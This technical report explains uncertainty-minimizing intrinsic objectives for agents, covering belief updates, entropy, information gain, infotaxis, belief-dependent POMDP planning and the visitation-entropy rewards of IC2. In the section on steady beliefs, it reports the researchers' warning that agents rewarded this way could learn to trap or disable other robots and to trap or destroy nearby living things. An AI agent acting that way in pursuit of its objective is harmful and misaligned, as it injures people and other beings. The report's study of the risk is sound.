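# Minimizing uncertainty about hidden states as an intrinsic objective for agents

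## Hidden states, beliefs and how their uncertainty is measured

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. Agents rarely see everything that matters to their choices. A household robot's camera, for example, covers one room at a time. The hidden state is the true condition of the world, including the parts out of view. An agent can still keep a belief about it, which here means a probability distribution over the possible hidden states, given everything the agent has observed and done.

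Designers usually tell an agent what to do through a reward, a number that a learning algorithm tries to maximize over time. An extrinsic reward measures success at a task, such as points in a game or parcels delivered. With an intrinsic objective, the agent computes its score from its own observations, beliefs or model of the world, without reference to a task. The designer still chooses the objective; "intrinsic" refers to where the score comes from. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue that intrinsic objectives are useful in practice because extrinsic rewards may carry too little information to get an agent to explore and understand a world that it sees only in part.

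This report examines certainty about the hidden state as an intrinsic objective for agents. Curiosity is one way to satisfy this objective, but not the only one. Rhinehart and colleagues give the example of an agent outdoors that loses sight of a goat. The agent can find the goat, which settles where the goat is now. It can also build a fence around the goat, after which it needs to check the goat's location much less. A reward for certainty may lead the agent to search, build the fence, do both or do neither, depending on which uncertainty the reward measures and when.

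### The decision process without its reward

The usual model of acting with incomplete sight is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots its turns and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. The process has these parts:

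- a set of states *s*, exactly one of which is true at any moment;
- a set of actions *a*;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*;
- a set of observations *o*, with an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent receives *o* after it takes action *a* and the world lands in s′.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Kaelbling and colleagues also include a reward R(s, a). Rhinehart and colleagues omit the reward and call the resulting model a controlled hidden Markov process. An intrinsic objective then takes the reward's place.

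Rewarding certainty requires a small extension of the framework, because R assigns a number to a state and an action, whereas certainty is a property of the belief. *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees* (Yotam and Indelman, 2023) uses a version in which the reward can depend on the belief. Its general reward is the sum of a belief-dependent term and a weighted state-dependent term, such as distance to a goal. Setting the weight to zero leaves only the intrinsic, belief-dependent term.

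The model has no separate category of sensing actions. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that, in general, every action both changes the world and provides information. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions arrives later, and a robot that drives into a dead end learns where it is from the crash.

### Updating a belief

An agent that tracks a full probability distribution over states, rather than only the most probable state, keeps a record of how uncertain it is. The office robot, for example, might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. A single best guess would leave out this uncertainty about the floor, which is the reason the robot ought to look for a sign on the wall. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the distribution is also all the memory the agent needs, because once the agent has computed its belief properly,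 its history adds no further information about the current state.

The update has two stages. After choosing an action, the agent pushes its old belief *b* through the transition function and gets a forecast of the next state:

b⁻(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

Yotam and Indelman call this the propagated belief. When the observation arrives, the agent applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each forecast probability by the probability of the observation in that state and rescaling so that the results sum to one:

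b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) b⁻(s′) / Pr(o | a, b)

Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor with four cells. Cell 3 is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look identical. The actions EAST and WEST succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise move the agent the opposite way. If an end wall blocks the move, the agent stays put. At the start, the agent assigns probability 1/3 to each of cells 1, 2 and 4.

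If the agent moves EAST, it can reach cell 3 from cell 2 by a successful move or from cell 4 by a failed one, so the predicted probability of cell 3 is 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.333. The same calculation gives 0.067 for cell 1 and 0.300 each for cells 2 and 4. If the agent then does not see the goal, it can rule out cell 3. Dividing the other probabilities by their sum, 0.667, gives a new belief of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for cells 1 to 4. After a second move EAST, again without seeing the goal, the probability of cell 4 is 0.74. Some doubt remains until the agent sees the goal, because any move may have failed.

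### Entropy in bits

Shannon entropy turns the spread of such a distribution into a single number:

H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A distribution that puts all the probability on one state has an entropy of 0. Two equally likely states give 1 bit and four give 2 bits, while a 90/10 split between two states gives 0.47 bits. For any fixed number of states, entropy is highest when all are equally likely. When the state is continuous, such as a position in metres, an integral replaces the sum. As Yotam and Indelman set out, the entropy of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) belief then depends only on its covariance, which describes how wide the bell is and in which directions.

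Entropy measures how certain the agent is, not whether it is right. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model of the world's dynamics. But an agent with a wrong transition function can be very confident in a false belief, and the entropy will be as low as for an equally confident correct belief.

The update has two stages, each with its own entropy. *Predicted entropy* is the entropy of the forecast b⁻, after the agent has chosen an action and before it observes anything. *Belief entropy* is the entropy of b′, after the latest observation. In the corridor, the agent starts at 1.58 bits. Going EAST spreads the probability over all four cells, which raises the predicted entropy to 1.83 bits. Not seeing the goal then lowers the belief entropy to 1.37 bits, and seeing it would lower it to 0. Yotam and Indelman describe the same pattern in robots that map their surroundings,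 where motion adds uncertainty and measurement usually removes some.

An observation usually reduces the agent's uncertainty, but a single observation can increase it. Suppose a machine is faulty with probability 0.1, and an alarm is right nine times in ten whether or not there is a fault. Before listening, the agent's entropy is 0.47 bits. If the alarm sounds, Bayes' rule gives even odds of a fault, and the entropy rises to 1 bit. If the alarm stays silent, which is much more likely, the entropy falls to about 0.10 bits. The average entropy after listening, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.26 bits, so listening reduces the entropy by 0.21 bits on average. This expected fall, from predicted entropy to belief entropy, is the *information gain* of the observation.

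### The identity behind the objective

An agent has to choose its action before it knows what it will observe, so what it can compare between actions is the expected belief entropy. The calculation starts from the mutual information between the next state and the observation, a standard measure of how much two uncertain quantities tell about each other:

I(s′; o) = Σ p(s′, o) log₂ [ p(s′, o) / (p(s′) p(o)) ]

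The joint probability p(s′, o) equals p(o) p(s′ | o), and p(s′ | o) is the updated belief b′. Substituting this cancels p(o) inside the logarithm and splits the sum in two:

I(s′; o) = Σ p(s′, o) log₂ p(s′ | o) − Σ p(s′, o) log₂ p(s′)

In the second sum, adding up over observations leaves Σ p(s′) log₂ p(s′), which is minus the predicted entropy. The first sum is minus the belief entropy, averaged over the observations that might arrive. Rearranged:

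**expected belief entropy = predicted entropy − information gain**

So information gain and mutual information are the same quantity. It is never negative, which is why the alarm could mislead on one occasion but not on average. It also cannot exceed the predicted entropy, because an observation cannot remove more uncertainty about the next state than the agent has.

An agent can therefore reduce the left-hand side through either term on the right. It can choose actions with predictable results, which lowers the predicted entropy, or actions that yield informative observations, which raises the information gain. The fence is an example of the first method, and the search for the goat is an example of the second.

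The corridor shows that the methods really do come apart. Suppose that the agent, with the same starting belief, goes WEST instead of EAST. An agent in cell 1 is stopped by the wall and an agent in cell 2 moves into cell 1, so the action sweeps two possibilities into one cell. The chance of then seeing the goal is 1/3, just as it was for EAST. Working out the entropies from the probabilities of Kaelbling and colleagues gives:

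| First action | Predicted entropy | Information gain | Expected belief entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAST | 1.83 bits | 0.92 bits | 0.91 bits |
| WEST | 1.30 bits | 0.92 bits | 0.38 bits |

An agent that maximizes information gain is indifferent between the two directions, while one that minimizes belief entropy goes WEST. WEST's advantage comes entirely from the wall, which lowers the predicted entropy below the initial 1.58 bits before the agent observes anything.

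### When certainty and information gain are the same goal

Much of the literature treats low belief entropy and high information gain as interchangeable. By the identity, for a choice made from a given belief, the two are guaranteed to rank actions the same way only if the predicted entropy does not depend on the action. The first term on the right is then constant, so actions differ only in their information gain.

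That condition is reasonable in sensor management, the field the equivalence comes from. Sensor management is the problem of deciding where to point a radar or which of several instruments to switch on, and pointing a radar at one part of the sky does not change where the aircraft fly. *A theoretical look at information-driven sensor management criteria* (Aoki, Bagchi and colleagues, 2011) concludes that a measure of information gain and the Shannon entropy give exactly the same result "for sensor management purposes". Rhinehart and colleagues cite this work when they write that minimizing belief entropy is equivalent to maximizing expected information gain, but they do not repeat the qualification. It matters for their agents, which can freeze moving objects and so change how predictable those objects are.

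The goals can conflict, which is much worse than the indifference in the corridor. Suppose an agent knows which face of a die is up. If it leaves the die alone, the predicted entropy, information gain and belief entropy are all zero. If it rolls the die and sees only whether the result is odd or even, the predicted entropy is 2.58 bits, the information gain is 1 bit, and the belief entropy is 1.58 bits. Rolling is therefore better for information gain but worse for belief entropy. Later in their paper, where they define a separate reward for information gain, Rhinehart and colleagues likewise note that an agent seeking information may cause chaotic events that it only partly understands, and end up less certain than if it had done nothing. That passage seems to me the more reliable of the two statements.

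### Uncertainty in the observations, the model and the long run

Some objectives in this field score what the agent's sensors receive and ignore the hidden state. One such quantity is *observation entropy*, the entropy of the agent's observations, which has two forms that are easy to confuse. If a screen strictly alternates between black and white, the next-observation entropy is zero because the agent always knows what comes next. The entropy of the observations pooled over time is 1 bit, because half are black and half are white.

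Mutual information is symmetric, so information gain also equals the entropy of the next observation minus the part due to noise. In the corridor, each cell has a fixed appearance, so there is no noise, and the information gain of 0.92 bits equals the entropy of an observation that shows the goal with probability one third. A television tuned to static has very high observation entropy, but all of it is noise, so watching it provides no information about the rest of the house.

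The corridor agent also knows the list of states and both probability functions from the start, which few real agents do. An agent that receives only camera images has to learn a model, which represents the hidden state with its own variable, the *latent state*. The agents that Rhinehart and colleagues train hold their beliefs over latent states. The entropy of those beliefs measures uncertainty only about what the model represents, so an agent whose model doesn't represent the goat has no uncertainty about it and no reason to look for it or fence it in. Learning the model requires another kind of information, *model information gain*, which is information about the model's unknown parameters, such as how goats tend to move, rather than about where this goat is now.

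Finally, an objective can cover a whole episode, which is one run of the process from start to finish. The *latent visitation* is the average of the agent's beliefs over the steps of an episode. Its entropy, the *visitation entropy*, is low only if the beliefs are sharp and stay the same.

### A particle in four cells

One small world will serve to compare these objectives. It contains four cells and a particle. At each step the particle jumps to one of the four cells with equal probability, wherever it was before, and it may land where it started. The agent knows this rule but does not know at the outset where the particle is. At each step it has three actions:

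- *hide*: the agent sees only a blank wall, and the particle goes on jumping;
- *watch*: the agent sees all four cells, and the particle goes on jumping;
- *stop*: the agent fixes the particle in the cell it occupies for the rest of the episode, with all four cells in view.

Hiding and watching have the same transition function and differ only in the observation function, while stopping changes the transition function. The example simplifies a test world that Rhinehart and colleagues call TwoRoom. In TwoRoom, an agent can stay in an empty "dark" room or enter a busy one, where it can find moving particles and tag them to stop them.

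Researchers have proposed four objectives for such an agent. In work on sensing, the agent chooses what to observe so that its belief becomes sharp. Rhinehart and colleagues have the agent minimize visitation entropy, which requires beliefs to be steady as well as sharp and so gives the agent a reason to keep the world from changing. In active inference, a theory of perception and action with roots in neuroscience, the agent scores its plans by *expected free energy*, which combines information gain, called *epistemic value*, with how well the expected outcomes fit the agent's preferences. Some researchers argue that it is enough to aim for predictable observations, because low observation entropy also keeps the entropy of the hidden state low.

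## Sharp beliefs as a goal for sensing

The oldest of the four objectives is simply to form a sharp belief. It suits problems where the only goal is to find something out, such as when a doctor orders tests to reach a diagnosis or a robot looks for the source of a gas leak. The agent picks the actions that most reduce the expected entropy of its belief, regardless of their other effects.

The case for this objective is strongest when the agent's actions cannot affect what it wants to know. A blood test, for example, doesn't change which disease the patient has. As with the radar in the previous section, the agent can then become more certain only by learning. Without the stop action, an agent in the four-cell world cannot make the particle easier to predict. Its uncertainty stays at 2 bits if it hides and drops to 0 after every jump if it watches.

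### Robots that need to know where they are

A robot may have a good map of a building without knowing where on the map it is. In active localization, the robot chooses its movements to find out. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi et al., 2025) credits the problem to a 1997 paper by Burgard, Fox and Thrun and describes the goal as minimizing uncertainty about the robot's state rather than reaching a destination.

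The office robot from the previous section compares its possible moves by the entropy it expects its belief to have after each one. Suppose it is equally likely to be on the fourth or seventh floor, as far as it knows, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The corridor ahead looks the same on both floors, so driving along it would leave the expected entropy at 1 bit. A sign by the lift shows the floor number, and the robot reads it correctly nine times in ten. Reading the sign would leave a 90/10 belief, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the robot goes to the sign.

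Unlike the blood test, driving changes the hidden state, which is this robot's own position. Driving can also make the position less certain, since wheels slip. Benchetrit and colleagues therefore reward the fall in entropy from one belief to the next. They call this information gain, but information gain as defined earlier starts from the forecast after the move. Their version lowers the reward by any uncertainty that the move adds. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to the initial entropy minus the final entropy, so only the sharpness of the last belief matters. Rolling the die from the previous section would lower an agent's reward by 1.58 bits.

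### Following a scent without a gradient

Bacteria find food by moving towards higher concentrations of a nutrient. This doesn't work for a moth following a scent over a long distance, because turbulent air breaks the scent into scattered patches. The moth detects a patch only occasionally, and the average concentration is too noisy to show a direction. *‘Infotaxis’ as a strategy for searching without gradients* (Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman, 2007) proposes that a searcher in these conditions should choose its moves by how much information it expects them to give about the source's location, instead of following concentration.

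The searcher keeps a belief about the source's location. It needs a model of how often it should detect the scent at one place if the source is at another. Each detection, or hit, raises the probability of locations that would produce frequent hits at the searcher's position, and each stretch without a hit lowers that probability. The searcher also rules out every place it has visited without finding the source.

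At each step, the searcher can move to a neighbouring point on a grid or stand still. Vergassola and colleagues calculate the expected change in entropy for each option r′ as follows:

ΔS = P(r′) × (−S) + (1 − P(r′)) × [ρ₀ΔS₀ + ρ₁ΔS₁ + …]

Here S is the current entropy and P(r′) is the probability that the source is at r′. If the searcher finds the source there, the entropy falls from S to zero, which gives the first term. The second term covers the case where the source is elsewhere, where ρₖ is the probability of getting *k* hits at r′ and ΔSₖ is the resulting change in entropy. Under infotaxis, the searcher always chooses the option with the largest expected fall in entropy.

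A small example shows how the two terms compete. Suppose the source is equally likely to be at any of eight sites, so the entropy is 3 bits. The searcher can step onto one of the sites, where it would smell nothing if the source is at any of the other seven. Or it can step to an empty point downwind of four sites, where it would get an average of two hits if the source is at one of those four, and none otherwise. With an average of two, the probability of no hits is e⁻², or about 0.135.

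| Move | Outcome | Probability | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step onto a site | Source found | 0.125 | −3.00 bits |
| | Source not found | 0.875 | −0.19 bits |
| | *Expected change* | | *−0.54 bits* |
| Step to the empty point | At least one hit | 0.43 | −1.00 bits |
| | No hits | 0.57 | −0.47 bits |
| | *Expected change* | | *−0.70 bits* |

The searcher goes to the empty point, although it knows the source isn't there. Suppose it then gets a hit, which leaves four possible sites and 2 bits of uncertainty. Another point that split those four into two pairs equally well would again be worth 0.70 bits. But stepping onto one of the four sites is now worth 0.81 bits, so the searcher starts checking sites directly. It needs no separate rule for when to stop gathering evidence. As Shraiman put it in Scientific American's *Helping Bomb-Sniffers Make Sense of Scents*, finding the source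 is "a very informative step".

(The example uses exact probabilities for the hits. Vergassola and colleagues use a single Poisson distribution with the average hit rate, which is a close approximation when hits are rare.)

The searcher aims to reach the source quickly, and entropy is a stand-in for that aim. Vergassola and colleagues justify using it by showing that the expected search time is at least e^(S−1) steps, where S is the entropy calculated with natural logarithms. For eight equally likely sites, the bound is 8/e, or about 2.9 steps. Checking the sites one by one, at one step per check, would take 4.5 steps on average. High entropy therefore rules out a fast search, but low entropy doesn't guarantee one, because the searcher may know exactly where the source is and still be far away.

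Their simulations suggest that the stand-in works well. On a grid of 512 by 512 points without wind, the average search time grew in proportion to the initial distance once that distance was large, while averaging out the noise in the concentration would take a time that grows exponentially with distance. Very long searches were also rare. The probability of a search time T fell exponentially with T, whereas it falls as 1/T² for a searcher that wanders at random. The remaining search time rose exponentially with the entropy of the belief, as expected from the bound.

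Without wind or hits, the searcher moved in a widening spiral. With wind, it alternated between moving upwind and sweeping widely across the wind, much as moths and birds do. Vergassola and colleagues warn that similar paths do not imply similar mechanisms, and they doubt that a single cell could perform the calculation.

They also tested the searcher on recorded images of dye in a turbulent water jet, which its model described only roughly. The model treated hits as independent, but real patches of dye produce hits in clusters, so the searcher circled around places where it had just had a hit. The search took about twice as long as it did with independent hits but still succeeded, which shows that infotaxis tolerates some error in the model. The searcher also plans only one move ahead, so it is not guaranteed to find the fastest route.

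In all of these tests the source stays put whatever the searcher does, so minimizing belief entropy amounts to maximizing information gain.

### Why ordinary rewards cannot pay for certainty

Looking several moves ahead requires a planning framework, but the standard POMDP rewards states, not beliefs. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, explain why such an ordinary reward can't pay for certainty. The agent doesn't know the state, so it uses the expected value of the reward r(s, a):

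ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) r(s, a)

This expression is linear in the belief. With two states, its graph is a straight line between the reward for being sure of the first state and the reward for being sure of the second. If a designer tries to encourage certainty by setting both rewards to 1, an agent with a 50/50 belief also gets 1, because a straight line can't be high at both ends and low in the middle.

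Negative entropy suits sensing as a reward because it is convex, meaning that the reward for a mixture of two beliefs is never higher than the average of their separate rewards. The possible beliefs after an observation average out to the forecast before it, so under a convex reward an observation can never lower the expected reward. Araya-López and colleagues use log₂|S| − H(b), where |S| is the number of states. For two states, this equals 1 when the agent is sure, 0.53 for a 90/10 belief and 0 for a 50/50 belief.

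One objection is that a designer could keep the ordinary reward and add a final action in which the agent guesses the state and earns a point if it is right. The agent would then gather information to improve its guess. Araya-López and colleagues accept that this works for problems such as diagnosis, and that information is arguably always a means to an end. They reply that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it. A surveillance system, for example, never reaches a final guess, and its designer may not know in advance what it will find or how anyone should respond.

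The two approaches are closely related. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, note that a framework by Spaan and colleagues with linear rewards is provably equivalent to one with piecewise-linear belief rewards. For example, if an agent earns 1 for guessing the state correctly and always guesses the most likely state, its expected reward is that state's probability, which is a convex, piecewise-linear function of the belief. Prediction actions can therefore replace many rewards for certainty, though they can't reproduce entropy exactly. Belief-dependent rewards let the designer specify the measure of certainty directly.

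That freedom also means the designer has to choose what the agent should be certain about. Entropy counts doubt between two harmless illnesses as heavily as doubt between a harmless one and a fatal one. A designer can instead measure the entropy of a single variable, such as whether the illness is fatal, or give some states more weight. The reward can also combine certainty with task performance. *Model Identification Adaptive Control with ρ-POMDP Planning* (Ho, Jamgochian and Kochenderfer, 2025) includes unknown physical quantities in the hidden state, such as the mass of a pole that a cart has to balance. The agent must learn these quantities while controlling the system, a problem known as dual control. Active inference's expected free energy can also serve as a belief-dependent reward.

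### Planning with a curved reward

A planner has to compute a value function, which gives the total future reward an agent can expect from each belief if it acts as well as possible. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Even with two states there are infinitely many beliefs, so the planner can't list the values one by one.

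In an ordinary POMDP, the value function for any finite number of steps is the upper surface of a finite set of planes, so the planner only has to store the planes. An entropy reward is curved, and the exact formula for the value function soon becomes unmanageable. But Araya-López and colleagues prove that a convex reward gives a convex value function. They can then approximate the curved reward with tangent planes and use the existing algorithms with small changes.

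For two states, a planner can approximate the reward 1 − H(b) with three tangent lines, drawn where the probability of the first state is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. At each belief, it uses the highest of the three lines. The approximation is exact at those three points and too low everywhere else. Its largest error is 0.16 bits, at probabilities of about 0.27 and 0.73. Adding more tangents shrinks the error but gives the planner more lines to handle.

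The usual proof of a limit on the error requires a Lipschitz function, one whose value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Entropy isn't Lipschitz, because its slope is infinite where a probability reaches zero, so Araya-López and colleagues use a weaker condition that it does satisfy. They show that the error in the reward goes to zero as the tangent points fill the space of beliefs. With exact updates, the error in the value function is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the bound on the reward error, or 20 times that bound when the discount factor γ is 0.95.

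Requiring a convex reward excludes some goals, such as protecting someone's privacy by keeping an observer uncertain, because a reward for uncertainty is concave. Earlier researchers replaced convexity with the Lipschitz condition, but for tasks with no fixed end their guarantee only covered discount factors below 0.5. A reward five steps ahead counts for 3% of an immediate one at a discount factor of 0.5, compared with 77% at a more typical 0.95. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) extends the guarantee to every discount factor below 1. Entropy does not meet the Lipschitz condition, so it must still be approximated first.

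Molloy tests the result on an agent in a three-by-three grid whose edges wrap around. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The agent sees only whether its cell is black or white. One reward is higher when the agent is more certain which column it is in, with extra weight on the third column, and another is higher when it is less certain. The table gives averages over 100 trials of 100 steps, with a discount factor of 0.95.

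| Policy | Steps with the correct column as best guess | Probability given to the true column |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for certainty | 98.8 | 0.98 |
| Random moves | 83.8 | 0.78 |
| Rewarded for uncertainty | 37.2 | 0.34 |

The agent rewarded for uncertainty does barely better than a blind guess among three columns. The random agent does well, which shows that it is easy for an agent to work out its location in this grid, so the planner has only a modest advantage in the certainty task. Molloy has not yet proved a bound on how well the resulting policies perform.

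Larger problems require sampling. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures, mostly the promising ones. An ordinary POMDP planner that uses it can follow one simulated state at a time, because averaging the state rewards gives the correct expected reward. This fails when the reward depends on certainty, because a belief made from a single sampled state always has zero entropy. Thomas and colleagues therefore carry a small set of sampled states, or particles, through each simulation. Neither of their two algorithms needs a convex or Lipschitz reward. One calculates exact beliefs and needs only a bounded reward to converge, such as a reward that a museum guard gets only when the probability of a visitor's location exceeds some threshold. The other is faster and estimates beliefs from particles, but their convergence proof for it requires a continuous reward, which excludes the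 guard's threshold.

Benchetrit and colleagues extend this approach to continuous positions and movements. Their planner, ρPOMCPOW, adds particles to a simulated belief each time it revisits that belief, so its entropy estimates improve as it runs. A common entropy estimator compares every pair of particles, so recalculating it from scratch takes time quadratic in the number of particles. ρPOMCPOW updates the previous estimate instead, which takes linear time.

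In Benchetrit and colleagues' active localization test, a robot moves among obstacles and gets noisy readings from the nearest beacon, with distant beacons being more informative. It is rewarded for the fall in entropy, minus penalties for moving and colliding. Over 1,000 trials, a rival planner with a fixed number of particles averaged 36.7 points with 0.1 seconds to plan and 38.7 with one second. ρPOMCPOW averaged 29.0 and 45.9. It did worse with 0.1 seconds because its early beliefs contained few particles. Benchetrit and colleagues have not proved that it converges to the best plan, and they report that calculating the belief reward remains the main bottleneck.

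Yotam and Indelman reduce that computation differently. A mapping robot may expect to observe hundreds of landmarks at once. Their method splits these future observations into groups and uses the groups to calculate upper and lower bounds on the expected entropy. If the worst case for one action is better than the best case for another, the robot can choose between them without calculating the expected entropy exactly. For Gaussian beliefs, they derive a speed-up of at least four times.

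### The current state, the whole path or the starting point

So far, the agent has wanted to know the state now. It might instead want to know the whole path that led there, or only where things began. These goals call for different observations. Suppose the particle in the four-cell world makes ten jumps, and the agent can watch or hide after each one but cannot stop the particle. The table shows how uncertain the agent is at the end:

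| When the agent watches | Last position | All ten positions | First position |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the last jump only | 0 bits | 18 bits | 2 bits |
| After the first jump only | 2 bits | 18 bits | 0 bits |
| After every jump | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The entropy of the whole path, given all the observations, is called smoother entropy, because "smoothing" means using later observations to improve estimates of earlier states. Shi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Active Perception with Initial-State Uncertainty*, report that Molloy and Nair rewrote a path entropy of this kind as a sum over steps, which lets standard POMDP solvers handle it. The rules of entropy show why this is possible. Each new step changes the expected entropy of the path by:

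average entropy of the next state, given the current state and action − information gain

The first term is the randomness of the move. An agent can calculate both terms from its current belief and its action, so it doesn't need to remember the whole path. For the particle, each jump adds 2 bits of uncertainty, and watching the particle removes them.

Shi and colleagues study an agent that can't affect the world and only chooses which sensor to query. Its objective is to minimize the entropy of the initial state given everything it has observed by the end. This is useful when the initial state represents something fixed, such as what kind of robot has entered a building.

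They prove that no reward based only on the current belief about the initial state can sum over the steps to the negative of this entropy. In their counterexample, the initial state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first observation reveals the state, so the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0 and the agent should earn a reward of 1. The second observation adds no information, so the agent should earn 0. But the belief is the same after both observations, so a reward that depends only on the belief can't be 1 the first time and 0 the second.

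Shi and colleagues conclude that the problem can't be reduced to a POMDP with a belief-based reward, but their proof only rules out a reward that depends on one belief at a time and is added up at every step. A reward for the fall in entropy between two successive beliefs, like the one Benchetrit and colleagues use, gives 1 and then 0, as required. So does a single reward at the end of the episode. The counterexample also applies to a current state that never changes, so it doesn't depend on the state being in the past. The initial state differs in the memory it requires, because the agent needs a joint belief about the initial and current states to predict future observations.

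Their own solution skips the step-by-step reward. It adjusts the agent's policy directly, making a sequence of sensor choices more likely if that sequence tends to leave little entropy at the end. They test it on a grid where one of three types of robot, with prior probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, is moving towards its goal. Each type has its own starting point, and the robots sometimes slip into a neighbouring cell. The agent has five sensors with different ranges but can query only one at a time, and a sensor misses a robot within its range 10% of the time. The agent remembers only its last two observations when choosing a sensor.

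The prior has an entropy of 1.36 bits, and about 0.22 remained after training, apparently also in bits. In sample runs, the trained agent gave the true type probabilities of 0.94, 0.96 and 1.00 for the three types, while the best random policy reached 0.93, 0.45 and 0.81. These are illustrative runs, not averages, and random policies are a weak comparison. A better test would include an agent trained to track the robot's current position, to show how much the choice of target matters.

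A follow-up, *Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks* (Shi, Dorothy and Fu, 2025), lets the agent's actions change the world as well as what it observes. In its example, a robot patrols a building and also wants to know whether an intrusion has occurred. The robot's objective combines the probability of completing the patrol with the entropy of the answer. The robot could lower that entropy by checking the rooms where an intruder might have been. If it could also lock the doors, it could lower the entropy by making an intrusion impossible.

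## Steady beliefs as a goal for control

A robot that locks the doors against intruders becomes more certain about the building's state without learning anything new. Rhinehart and colleagues encourage this kind of intervention by rewarding agents for beliefs that are both certain and steady.

In the goat example, an agent with this goal first finds the goat and then fences it in, so that what it has just learned about the goat's position stays correct. It then builds a house, where conditions hardly change with the weather.

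An agent with a weaker goal builds less. If it only wants its next observation to be predictable, it can move to a quiet spot and ignore the goat. An agent that wants sharp beliefs will look for the goat and may make it easier to predict, but has no reason to prevent changes it can foresee. If the goat walks the same circuit every day, an agent that has learned the circuit always knows where the goat is and doesn't need a fence. An agent that wants steady beliefs still has a reason to build one, because its belief changes whenever the goat moves. Rhinehart and colleagues prefer this last goal because they speculate that an agent has to learn more complex behaviour to prevent change.

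They also warn that several robots with this objective in the same place would probably learn to trap or disable each other, since each is a source of uncertainty to the rest. Such a robot might also trap or destroy nearby living things, unless it estimated that cooperating with them would reduce its uncertainty more.

### What visitation entropy measures

Write qₜ for the agent's belief at step *t* of an episode with *T* steps, and *z* for a latent state. The latent visitation is the average of these beliefs:

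q̄(z) = (1/T) Σₜ qₜ(z)

A short calculation shows how much sharpness and steadiness each contribute to the visitation entropy. Start with the entropy of q̄ and replace the q̄ outside the logarithm with the average that defines it:

H(q̄) = −Σ q̄(z) log₂ q̄(z) = (1/T) Σₜ [ −Σ qₜ(z) log₂ q̄(z) ]

The term in square brackets is the cross-entropy of qₜ and q̄. Adding and subtracting log₂ qₜ(z) splits it into two parts:

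−Σ qₜ log₂ q̄ = −Σ qₜ log₂ qₜ + Σ qₜ log₂ (qₜ/q̄) = H(qₜ) + KL(qₜ‖q̄)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Averaging over the episode gives:

**visitation entropy = mean belief entropy + mean divergence of the beliefs from their average**

In the four-cell world, the three actions mix the two terms differently. The table counts the agent's ten beliefs, one after each step.

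| Action at every step | Mean belief entropy | Mean divergence | Visitation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Watch | 0 | 1.75 bits on average | 1.75 bits on average |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that hides keeps the same vague belief throughout. If it watches the particle instead, it is always sure where the particle is, but that location changes from one step to the next, and its score approaches 2 bits as the episode gets longer. Both terms are zero only if the agent stops the particle.

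Visitation entropy depends on how the episode's time is shared among states, not on how often the state changes, because the order of the beliefs doesn't affect their average. A goat that spends the first half of the episode in the field and the second half in the woods adds 1 bit of visitation entropy, and so does a goat that switches between them at every step. Moving the goat to a better pen halfway through is therefore penalized as much as letting it wander between two fields all day.

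The score also depends on which beliefs are averaged. Rhinehart and colleagues' formal definition averages over everything that could happen under the agent's policy, including different starting positions. By that definition, all three actions in the four-cell world score 2 bits, because a stopped particle is equally likely to be in any of the four cells. Their algorithm averages only the beliefs of the current episode. They describe this as an estimate of the formal quantity and say they could extend it to several episodes, which would take more computation.

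But the single-episode version rewards the agent for stopping the particle anywhere, while the cross-episode version requires it to bring the particle to the same cell every time. The rest of this section uses the single-episode version because it fits the goat example, where the agent can put the fence wherever it finds the goat.

### Five rewards

A learning algorithm works better with a reward at every step than with one score at the end. Rhinehart and colleagues define several such rewards using the current belief qₜ, the running average q̄ of the beliefs so far, and the model's forecast p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) of the next latent state.

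| Reward | Formula | Highest when |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | −H(qₜ) | the current belief is sharp |
| State information gain | E[ KL(qₜ ‖ p(zₜ \| zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)) ] | the observation changes the forecast a lot |
| Niche creation | Σ qₜ log₂ q̄ | the current belief is sharp and familiar |
| IC2 | −KL(qₜ ‖ q̄) | the current belief matches the average |
| Niche creation plus information gain | sum of the two | the agent learns a lot and ends up in a familiar state |

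Intrinsic Control via Information Capture (IC2) is the name of both the method and its main reward. A niche is a set of conditions in which the agent can reliably remain. The niche creation reward applies SMiRL, an earlier method that rewards an agent for reaching familiar states, to the agent's beliefs.

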